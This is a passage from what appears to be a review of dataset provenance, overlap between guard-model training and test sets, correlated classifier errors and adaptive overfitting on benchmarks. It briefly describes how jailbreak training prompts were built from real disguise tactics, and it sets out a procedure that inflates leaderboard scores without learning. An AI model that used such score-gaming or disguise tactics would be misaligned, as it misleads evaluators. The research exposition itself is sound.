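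Matching images also can't show which dataset came first or what happened in between. The researchers therefore propose MAP (Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance), a short, standard file that software can read. It lists the collection's source datasets and known overlaps, and describes how the makers handled duplicates. For each source, it records whether they used all or part of it, which earlier dataset it came from, how they changed the images, and which licence applies. The researchers have also put about 526,000 of their codes online, so that a hospital can check its own scans for overlaps without uploading them.

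MAP would have shown the link between AbdomenAtlas 1.1 and CADS if the makers of both had filled it in correctly. But the researchers acknowledge that many makers of collections know only the name and citation of each source, not its full history. The European Union's AI Act gives some of them a reason to find out, because its rules for high-risk systems cover the origin of training data. However, MAP describes only datasets and collections, so it does not track the models trained on them.

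### Pretrained weights

A developer who starts from a pretrained model receives only its weights, not the examples used to train it, but the weights still carry some of the dataset's gaps. If the pretraining scans came mostly from adults, for instance, the model may have learned few features that help with children's scans, and a small fine-tuning set may not make up for this. If the pretraining used labels, the weights also reflect the choices made in labeling.

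This route is attractive where labelled data are scarce. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (Ghamizi, Kanli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 161 datasets and 86 large pretrained models for brain imaging. Such models can greatly reduce the number of labelled scans that a new task requires. A hospital might fine-tune one of them on a few hundred of its own scans and then test it on a public dataset. The hospital could easily check its own training scans for overlap with the test data, but the model's weights contain no list of the scans used in pretraining, so it would have to rely on whatever the model's makers had published.

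Guard models follow the same pattern. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, researchers built RouteGuard, a system that sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist classifiers. They made every specialist by fine-tuning the smallest Qwen3Guard model. They kept ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation out of this fine-tuning so that they could test on unfamiliar sources. This rules out overlap at the last stage of training, but anyone who wants to know whether those prompts were new to the finished system also needs the training record of Qwen3Guard. (Test items that turn up in the huge text collections behind language models raise a similar problem.)

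### Labels from another model

Sometimes a dataset's judgements spread without its examples. A developer collects new examples, has a model trained on the dataset label them, and trains a classifier on the result. The new classifier can then learn the first model's mistakes even if the two share no training examples. These labels look the same as labels from people unless somebody has recorded where they came from.

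WildGuardMix contains labels from two such models. Rao and colleagues took 1,888 real user prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and labeled them with OpenAI's moderation tool. These prompts make up only about 2% of the training data, but the tool also influenced other prompts in the dataset. To write realistic jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, Rao and colleagues first used the tool to pick out potentially harmful messages from the same two collections. GPT-4 then extracted the tactics in those messages, and software combined them into new prompts. The training set includes 22,700 of these adversarial prompts without responses, about half of them harmless. If the moderation tool missed some kind of disguise, that tactic was less likely to enter the data. The tool's blind spots could therefore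 affect what WildGuard catches, even for people who have never used OpenAI's tool.

GPT-4 also labelled and filtered many of the synthetic responses. In an audit of 500 items, its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of prompts and 95% of refusals, but on only 82% of judgements of whether a response was harmful. People find these cases difficult too, so not every disagreement is GPT-4's mistake. On the test set, the three annotators' agreement about harmful responses was only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

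Later datasets depend on models even more. The training data for Roblox Guard 1.0, the filter described in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, includes synthetic conversations that one group of language models wrote and another group labelled. All the examples in GuardZoo, the benchmark behind RouteGuard, were relabelled. GuardZoo is presented as human-annotated, but a label was accepted without human review whenever three commercial language models agreed. This settled 62% of the cases, and people decided the remaining 12,327. Agreement among three models is better evidence than one model's label, but it offers little protection against a mistake that all three make.

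### The same sources in guard models

Four datasets appear repeatedly in recent work on guard models: WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and Nvidia's Aegis family of safety datasets. GuardZoo takes 25,567 of its examples, or 79%, from these four. Another merged collection, GuardReasonerTrain, combines all four into 127,000 examples and adds written reasoning from other models. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) used GuardReasonerTrain to train a guard model called CoLaGuard.

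Two other models use fewer sources. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents HERALD, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) presents JDPI, which compares each input with typical harmful and harmless examples. The table shows where the four datasets appear in these models' training and testing. The five models are examples, not a representative sample of the field.

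| Model | WildGuardMix | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard | train, test | train, test | train, test | train, test |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | train, test | train, test | test | train, test |
| RouteGuard | train, test | train, test | test | train, test |
| HERALD | train, test | – | test | test |
| JDPI (one version per dataset) | train, test | train, test | – | – |

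Many of the published results are same-source scores, meaning that the test data comes from the same datasets as the training data. The prompts themselves are not necessarily the same, because most of these datasets have separate training and test sets. About two-thirds of the 14,724 items in CoLaGuard's tests come from the four datasets that supplied its training data, so its average mostly reflects how well it handles material similar to what it was trained on.

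Merging can also put official test examples into training data. Qiu and Li pooled the official training and test sets of WildGuardMix, drew 60,000 examples and split them into new training and test sets. Their new test set is separate from their training data, but anyone who later ran the resulting version of JDPI on the official WildGuardMix test set could be testing it on prompts it was trained on.

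Some of the four also overlap. Rao and colleagues included 9,491 prompts from existing safety datasets in WildGuardMix, some of them from conversations released by Anthropic that are also part of the Aegis training set. The same Anthropic prompt can therefore reach CoLaGuard twice, through WildGuardMix and through Aegis, and may have two different labels because the datasets define harm differently. Roblox Guard keeps each dataset's own labels and categories, whereas GuardZoo replaces them with a single scheme.

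WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, a popular test of whether a filter can recognise jailbreaks, are more closely related. Both contain prompts made with WildTeaming, software that turns plain requests into adversarial ones using tactics taken from real conversations. Some developers still train on one dataset and treat the other as an independent test. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that the version of its guard model ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix reached an F1 of 97.6 on WildJailbreak, and calls this an "out-of-domain evaluation". Qiu and Li also include training on one and testing on the other among the twelve combinations they use to measure how well JDPI performs on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

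After a reviewer raised the problem, Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledged that WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix both draw on WildChat, and they tried to measure how much this matters. They selected 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared little wording with the WildGuardMix training data and used attack strategies absent from it. HERALD's F1 fell from 98.4 on the full test to 95.7 on this subset. The scores of two simpler methods, also trained on WildGuardMix, fell by 4.1 and 3.7 points.

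These drops would overstate the effect of the overlap if the selected prompts were also harder. Scores also fell for two guard models that, according to Mohammad and Bayazıt, had no overlap with WildGuardMix. ShieldGemma-2 fell by 2.7 points, as much as HERALD did, and Llama Guard 3 fell by 1.6. Overlap may therefore explain anywhere from none to about 2.5 points of the decline, depending on which models are compared. With only 412 prompts, a difference of a point or two could also be chance.

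Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that HERALD keeps a lead of about 2.5 to 3 points over the guard models on the selected prompts. But they report scores of 95.7 for HERALD and 94.8 for Llama Guard 3, a lead of only 0.9 points. On the full test, HERALD led the best guard model by 1.5 points. Even with low word overlap, the selected prompts aren't independent of the training data, because they come from a dataset built with the same software.

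## Why classifiers trained on the same data fail on the same cases

CoLaGuard, Roblox Guard 1.0 and RouteGuard were all trained on WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and Aegis data. If those datasets contain no examples of some kind of harmful request, all three classifiers may let such requests through, and switching from one to another may not help. Researchers have found many groups of classifiers that fail on the same cases more often than chance predicts. It is harder to show that shared data is the cause, because some cases are difficult for almost any classifier.

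### How shared data can lead to shared errors

Training fits a model to its examples, so a flaw in the examples can affect every model that fits them well. The dataset may lack some kinds of case, or some of its labels may be wrong in a consistent way, for instance because a single model, such as GPT-4, assigned many of them. Scattered labelling mistakes matter less because they don't push every model in the same direction. Some features may also predict the label only within the dataset. If most harmful prompts in the training data happened to be long, filters built by separate developers could all overlook short ones.

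Classifiers trained on the same sample can all fail on a kind of case that the sample lacks. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider several developers who train on one random sample. If a kind of case makes up a share p of the population, a sample of N cases has a (1 − p)^N chance of including none of them. A sample of 1,000 therefore has a 37% chance of missing a kind that makes up one case in a thousand. If it does, the models have no evidence that sets these cases apart, and all of them could get every such case wrong while losing only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

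Suppose instead that three developers each collected their own sample of 1,000. The chance that all three samples lacked these cases would be 0.37³, or about 5%. If the developers pooled and shared their 3,000 cases, the chance that the pool lacked the rare kind would also be about 5%, and each model would be much less likely to miss it than a model trained on only 1,000 cases. The danger in this example is that everyone relies on one small sample when they could have collected more, not that they share data. A larger sample doesn't help, though, if the collection method excludes some cases altogether, as when a set of scans comes from a hospital that treats only adults.

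Models trained on the same sample can still differ, because training involves chance, for example in the starting weights. Suppose a training run gets a particular case wrong 20% of the time. If the mistakes come entirely from unlucky samples, three models trained on one sample will all get the case wrong 20% of the time. If they come entirely from chance in training, three separate runs on that sample will all get it wrong only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. Three models trained on independent samples will all get it wrong 0.8% of the time in either situation. Cohen and colleagues draw this distinction because it limits what a developer can achieve without new data. Some training methods reduce joint errors that come from chance in training, but they cannot supply a kind of case that the sample lacks.

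### Measuring joint failure

A systemic failure is a case that every classifier in a given group gets wrong. Let eⱼ be the error rate of classifier j, and S the share of cases on which all k classifiers fail. If their errors were independent, S would equal the product of the error rates. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore divide the observed rate by the expected one:

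H = S / (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₖ).

A value of 1 means the classifiers fail together as often as they would if their errors were independent, and a higher value means they fail together more often.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied this comparison to commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. One of its eleven datasets, DIGIT, consists of about 2,000 recordings of spoken commands in ten classes. Microsoft's service got 21.7% of them wrong, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If these errors were independent, all three services would fail on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472, or 2.7%, of the recordings, which is about 53. They actually all failed on 12.9%, or about 258 recordings, nearly five times as many.

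The table compares DIGIT with three other datasets from the study. The last column gives the share of the most accurate service's errors that both rivals also made.

| Dataset | Task | Expected joint failure | Observed joint failure | Ratio H | Best service's errors shared by both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | Spoken commands | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| EXPW | Emotions in faces | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5.1 | 67% |
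| IMDB | Positive or negative text | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |
| WAIMAI | Positive or negative text | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |

The observed rate was above the expected rate on all eleven datasets, but the size of the ratio between the two rates is less informative. WAIMAI's ratio is more than four times DIGIT's, even though the rivals shared 59% of the best service's errors on both datasets. WAIMAI's ratio is higher mainly because the services are more accurate on that dataset, which makes the expected rate tiny. Ratios from different tasks should therefore be compared alongside the error rates.

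For two classifiers, researchers often use the error correlation instead:

ρ = (P(both wrong) − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

If two classifiers are each wrong on 10% of cases, then ρ is 0 when both are wrong on 1% of cases, 0.5 when both are wrong on 5.5%, and 1 when they are wrong on the same 10%.

Joint failures were also slow to disappear. Between 2020 and 2022 several of the commercial services became more accurate, but mostly on cases that their rivals already got right. Toups and colleagues found that cases both rivals got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes a service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's service, for example, corrected its mistakes on 78 WAIMAI texts that all three services had got wrong, but began to fail on 78 others that both rivals got wrong, so the number of systemic failures did not fall.

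### The cost for voting

Developers often combine classifiers in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. Suppose that three classifiers, each with an error rate of e, vote on every case. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or when all three are. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

If three classifiers each err on 10% of cases, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always give identical verdicts, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and a company that paid for all three gains no accuracy over using one. Partial similarity removes part of the benefit. If the three gave identical verdicts on a randomly chosen half of the cases and independent verdicts on the rest, each pair would have an error correlation of 0.5 and the majority would be wrong 6.4% of the time.

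The same reasoning applies to a bank that runs two guard models and blocks a prompt if either one flags it. If each misses 20% of harmful prompts, independent filters would together miss 4%, but very similar ones could miss nearly 20%. (Similarity has an advantage elsewhere, since researchers who compare many similar models are less likely to overfit a test set.)

### Shared mistakes among language models

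In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger group than three commercial services, using the answers of 71 language models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with a third if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

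Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often on both leaderboards, as did models with the same architecture on Hugging Face, where that information was available. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. A developer who picks the two best models from different companies may therefore get more shared errors than expected. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

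Even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. This might also explain part of the link with accuracy. Better models make fewer mistakes on easy questions, and the questions they still get wrong may be those with an especially plausible wrong option or a faulty answer key.

A newer study uses a stricter comparison. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question attracts wrong answers of one particular kind. They then calculated

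κ = (observed agreement on wrong answers − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

so that 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum. The average was about 0.14. Tempting answers therefore don't account for all of the agreement, but the remainder is modest. Some of it may still be due to difficulty, because the expected figure uses each model's average error rate and ignores the fact that some questions are harder than others.

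Tieman and Markou also measured how similarly the models write, by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by two models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. κ fell from 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. Comparing models' writing could therefore help a developer choose models that fail on different questions. But the study is observational, and it didn't test whether combining dissimilar models improves results.

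Other recent figures are higher, partly because they measure different things. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. It defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. By this definition, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, so much of the 0.77 may reflect how unpredictable the events were.

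*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by asking 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that give less weight to extreme quantities. Averaging the models' answers would therefore leave much of the error. Faulty reference answers were not the main cause, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Both papers list several possible causes, including similar training text, but neither can separate their effects.

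Highly correlated models can still fail on different people. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks of the kind that might inform decisions about individuals. The models were clearly similar, but it was rare for all of them to exclude the same person. Adding a model can reduce but never increase the number of cases that every model gets wrong, so systemic failure among 50 models is a much stricter standard than among the three services that Toups and colleagues compared.

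### Difficult cases or dependent classifiers?

Classifiers can fail on the same cases without influencing one another or sharing any flaw, if some cases are harder than others. For example, suppose three classifiers each have an error rate of 34% on the hardest quarter of cases and 2% on the rest, for an average of 10%. If their errors are independent within each group, all three fail on the same 0.25 × 0.34³ + 0.75 × 0.02³ of the cases, or just under 1%. That is about ten times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent across all cases, and the whole excess is due to differences in difficulty.

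Toups and colleagues found that differences in difficulty could reproduce much of the pattern in the commercial services, but only if about a quarter of the cases were some 3.5 times as hard as the average. They found more direct evidence in a set of face photographs, where the services failed together more often on images whose emotion human annotators disagreed about. But the services also failed together on some images that almost all annotators labelled the same way, so ambiguity is only part of the explanation.

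Experiments on ImageNet give stronger evidence that classifiers fail together because some images are harder than others. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 versions of an image classifier with different architectures, settings and random starting points. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the test images, and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. The models were roughly 69% accurate, so each pair would have been right or wrong together on 57% of images if their errors were independent, but the actual figure was about 87%. Wrong labels played only a minor part in this agreement. When people saw one image that every model got right and one that every model got wrong, they could tell which was which 81% of the time.

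Meding and colleagues then removed the images that every model had got right and those that every model had got wrong. Agreement on the rest fell sharply, in many cases to about the level expected if the models' errors were independent. Removing images on which all the models agree is bound to lower agreement somewhat, but the result shows that the models were less alike than the full test set suggested. It doesn't show why the 14.3% that every model got wrong were so hard. All the models were trained on ImageNet, and an image may be "impossible" because ImageNet has few training images like it.

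This ambiguity is at the centre of a dispute over the right baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Garg is an author of both papers.) They borrowed a model from educational testing, item response theory, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

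Here θⱼ is model j's ability, dᵢ is how easy question i is, aᵢ is how strongly success on that question depends on ability, and Φ turns the result into a probability. They subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result and checked whether the remainders were still correlated between models. When they assumed every question was equally difficult, most pairs of models looked strongly dependent. When they let difficulty vary, the excess correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

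The method can miss dependence among similar classifiers, so this result doesn't necessarily undermine the earlier findings. If several exact copies of one classifier were tested, they would all get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. Every question would therefore look extremely easy or extremely hard, and the calculation would detect no dependence. Jo and colleagues observed something similar with 40 random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) trained on the same census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The forests seemed almost independent when analysed without other kinds of model. Their similarity became visible only after the researchers added such models, whose different mistakes showed that some of the "hard" cases were hard only for random forests. OpenAI's models on HELM followed the same pattern.

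A baseline can also be so flexible that it accounts for every joint error. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint errors, some baseline reproduces it without any dependence between the models. In the extreme, an analyst could leave no errors unexplained by giving every model its own success probability on every question, set to 1 where the model was right and 0 where it was wrong. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers justify their baseline in advance, compare several, and include a varied set of models.

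The results for HELM are inconclusive because its models may be too similar to reveal what they have in common. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models are more varied, they fell into two clusters that matched their origins, such as a shared developer or model family, more closely than their strengths in particular subjects. This is fairly good evidence of some real dependence among the models on that leaderboard.

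Correcting for difficulty can remove the effect that a study of shared datasets is meant to measure. If speech services make more errors on an accent because their training recordings rarely include it, recordings with that accent will look "difficult". Toups and colleagues kept independence as their baseline partly because what is hard for one kind of classifier, or for people, may be easy for another. Independence is a reasonable baseline for judging how much protection a second classifier offers, because a joint failure has the same consequences whatever caused it. In the example with the hardest quarter of cases, a majority vote would be wrong 6.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% if the errors were independent, even though only difficulty links them. But judging whether new training data would help requires evidence about the cause.

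### Does sharing data cause the joint failures?

The commercial services can't be used to test whether shared training data causes shared failures, because their owners don't publish what they trained on. The language model studies compare existing models, which often have similar training text, architecture and fine-tuning, so the effect of each is hard to separate. Researchers get better evidence by training the classifiers themselves and changing one thing at a time.

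Bommasani and colleagues compared two ways of training models on three datasets, including German Credit and a large US census survey. In one condition, all the models trained on records of the same n people. In the other, each model trained on a different set of n people from the same dataset. The models predicted different things, such as whether a person had a job, had health insurance or was poor. The researchers repeated the comparison with four types of classifier and averaged each result over 25 trials.

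The models that shared training data generally failed on the same people more often, even though error rates in the two conditions were almost identical. Neither accuracy nor the difficulty of the test cases can explain the difference, so this is the clearest evidence that sharing data can itself cause joint failures. Looking only at accuracy would not have revealed the effect, nor would looking only at racial groups in the census data, where joint failure was close to the expected level.

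In some comparisons, however, models trained on the same data failed together about as often as models trained on separate data, or less often. Bommasani and colleagues note that systemic failures are few and vary a lot from one run to the next. The difference between the two conditions also shrank as the samples grew. This would be expected if chance features of each sample caused the difference, because two large random samples from one source have much the same contents.

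The experiment probably captures only part of the effect of sharing a public benchmark. Even the models with separate samples learned from the same dataset, so they shared the gaps in its collection and any consistent errors in its records. Collecting a second dataset in another way might reduce joint failures further, but this comparison doesn't show by how much. *Trivial or impossible* similarly reports that agreement between models stayed high whatever the researchers changed in the training procedure, including when models trained on non-overlapping parts of the data. It seems that models can make the same mistakes without seeing the same images, as long as the images come from the same source.

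In a further experiment, Bommasani and colleagues trained classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs. Some classifiers started from random weights and were trained only on CelebA, while others started from CLIP, a large model that OpenAI had trained on images and captions from the internet. The researchers expected the CLIP-based classifiers to be more alike because they had inherited the same weights, but those trained from scratch failed together more often. They suggested, but did not directly test, that the classifiers trained from scratch had learned CelebA's quirks, while CLIP's much broader training partly protected the others. If so, a shared pretrained model can sometimes reduce the harm from a shared narrow dataset.

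How often classifiers fail together also depends on how developers adapt the shared model. Classifiers built on CLIP failed together more often when developers kept its weights fixed and trained only a final layer than when they retrained the whole model. The same was true of text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa. But a third method, which changes fewer than 0.1% of RoBERTa's weights, produced shared failures about as often as retraining all of them. The number of weights two classifiers share is evidently a poor predictor of how similar their errors will be.

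In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) come closer to testing the effect of changing the dataset. They compared ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with models that differed from it to varying degrees, most with an accuracy between 74% and 78%. Models that differed only in their random starting weights made very similar errors. The errors became less alike as the researchers moved on to different settings, architectures and training objectives, and were least alike with models trained on other large datasets. A version of CLIP did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects but worse on nature.

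Combining classifiers trained on different data made them much more accurate. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of the images and ALIGN, a model trained on separate web data, on 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. However, the models trained on other datasets often also had a different training objective, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found the least similar errors where both the data and the objective differed. The data probably contributed, but how much is unclear.

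Classifiers trained on the same dataset can still make different errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of classifier on the same 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs. Two decision-tree methods had errors that were strongly correlated with each other, as did two convolutional networks (a design that scans an image for local patterns). But the convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other classifiers. This shows that the choice of algorithm affects how similar the errors are. The study didn't train classifiers on separate data for comparison, so it doesn't show what effect the shared images had.

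None of these experiments compares otherwise identical classifiers trained on one public benchmark with ones trained on several independently collected datasets for the same task. That comparison would come closest to measuring how reliance on a few datasets affects products in use. The existing evidence indicates that shared samples can make classifiers fail together more often at the same accuracy, and that classifiers trained on different sources tend to differ more. It doesn't establish that shared benchmarks caused the commercial services or the language models to fail together.

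### Whether shared failures do more harm than scattered ones

If shared data does make classifiers fail together, many critics think this is worse than the same number of failures spread over different people. For example, if three employers each wrongly reject the same two of ten good candidates, those two have no chance with any of them, whereas if each employer rejects a different two, every candidate still has a chance with at least one employer.

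In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute this argument for hiring. They consider the extreme case where every employer ranks candidates with the same algorithm. A candidate whom the first employer passes over may be the best one left when the second chooses. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether the employers use one algorithm or 90, though using different algorithms changes which ten.

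In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to select a quarter of the applicants for interviews, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had selected at random, only 0.3% would have been left out. But if all the firms judged perfectly and wanted the same skills, they would choose the same quarter and leave out 75%. So the fact that every firm rejected an applicant is not by itself evidence of error.

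The critics have a good reply where the benefit is not scarce. One patient's correct diagnosis doesn't use up another's, and a speech service can learn to recognise one caller without failing another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument depends on a fixed number of places. If employers hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, they would hire more people overall by using different algorithms.

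In medicine, too, shared failures can affect some groups more than others. Toups and colleagues examined two classifiers that judge from photographs whether a skin lesion is malignant. On the darkest skin, both classifiers failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than expected from their individual error rates. On the lightest skin, they did so 1.5 points less often than expected. A second opinion from another classifier would therefore have given patients with the darkest skin the least extra protection. Two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the classifiers' did, but the overlap did not differ significantly between skin tones.

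Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by a different objection, which is that several algorithms with different errors contain more information than one algorithm of the same quality. They answer that everyone could use a single system that combines the algorithms, which might do at least as well as using them separately, although they doubt that this is always practical. The combined system would also need algorithms that make different errors, which developers may not produce if they all train on the same few datasets.

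## What repeated use of one test set does to its scores

ImageNet researchers have scored models on the same pictures for years, and many kept adjusting a model until its score went up. The textbook procedure allows only one use of a test set. With each additional use, researchers learn a little more about the test set, and their next model may improve only on those particular examples. Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of scores that occurs when people choose or change models in response to earlier results on the same test set. It threatens even the most modest conclusion from a benchmark score, that the score would hold on new examples from the same source.

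### Models chosen in advance

Suppose somebody tests a single model on n examples that played no part in building it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured error R̂ is more than ε away from the true error R:

P(|R̂ − R| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n).

With k models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, or 2k exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives

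ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With 10,000 test examples and a 5% risk, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and only 3.0 points for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. The size of the test set matters more. With 1,700 prompts, roughly the size of the OpenAI Moderation set, the margin for accuracy is 3.3 points for one model and 5.6 points for a thousand.

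### Models chosen after seeing scores

This formula assumes that all k models were fixed before anyone saw a score. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) explain why it fails on a normal leaderboard, where a team's tenth model depends on how the first nine scored. The tenth model is therefore not independent of the test examples, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it.

One way to repair the bound is to count every model that the team might have tested. On n examples, a score can take n + 1 values, and each could lead to a different next model. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that k rounds can therefore lead to as many as (n + 1)^(k−1) models. With 10,000 examples, a bound that covers them all has a margin of about 21 points after 100 rounds, compared with 2.0 points for 100 models fixed in advance.

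The 21 points are a worst case, not an estimate of how wrong real scores are. But Blum and Hardt describe a procedure that raises a score with no learning at all. Suppose the task is to guess hidden yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit many random lists of labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each example, submit the majority vote of the kept lists.

Each kept list did slightly better than chance on the test examples by luck, and the vote adds up these small gains. With 4,000 test labels, a kept list is right about 50.6% of the time on average. After 1,000 submissions, the vote of the 500 or so kept lists would be right on about 61% of the test examples, but only half of any other examples. The false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test labels. Blum and Hardt simulated the procedure with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000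 determined the public score. The final list did well on those 4,000 and no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

An honest analyst could easily overfit to a test set by using it to select features. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets. The test score was not an independent measure of the classifier's accuracy because the analyst had already used the test set to select its features.

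### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish fewer scores. In their algorithm, the Ladder, a competition's organiser sets a step size η and compares each submission's error with the team's best published error. If the new error is lower by more than η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old figure.

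Suppose the step is 1 point and a team's best error is 20%. A model with an error of 19.4% leaves the published figure at 20%, and one with 18.7% lowers it to 19%. However many models the team submits, the figure can fall only about 100 times, so the bound has to cover far fewer possible sequences of published scores. With a well-chosen step, the published best score is off by at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the number of submissions again matters only through its logarithm. The guarantee covers only the best score so far. Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can give accurate scores for many more than n² models chosen in this way.

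A second version of the Ladder needs no fixed step size and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences in loss between the new model and the best one. This version withstood a stronger form of the random-label attack. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a real competition on photo quality, only a few places in the top ten changed. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness and reduced the error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting on small samples.

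Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout takes another approach. Developers can do whatever they like with the training set but can reach the test set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model, it works as follows:

1. Compare the model's average score on the training set with its average on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, return the training score.
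3. Otherwise, return the test score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is used up, stop answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, a developer whose model scores 90% in training and 89% on the test set sees 90%. If the test score is 80%, the developer sees that score with a little noise added and loses one unit of budget. Developers therefore learn almost nothing about the test set from models that generalise well. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individual records. In theory, the number of models can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

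On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result of 63%. In a second experiment, with 20 weakly informative features, the analyst still found a good classifier. But Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so the experiments show that the method can work in practice but do not confirm the formal guarantee.

Both algorithms need somebody to keep the test labels private and answer every request, and Thresholdout needs the test examples kept private too. A competition's organizers can do this, but neither algorithm helps with a benchmark whose labelled test set anyone can download.

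### Rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years with no such protection. To measure the effect on scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They drew pictures from the original sources, a large archive of tiny images for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet, and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

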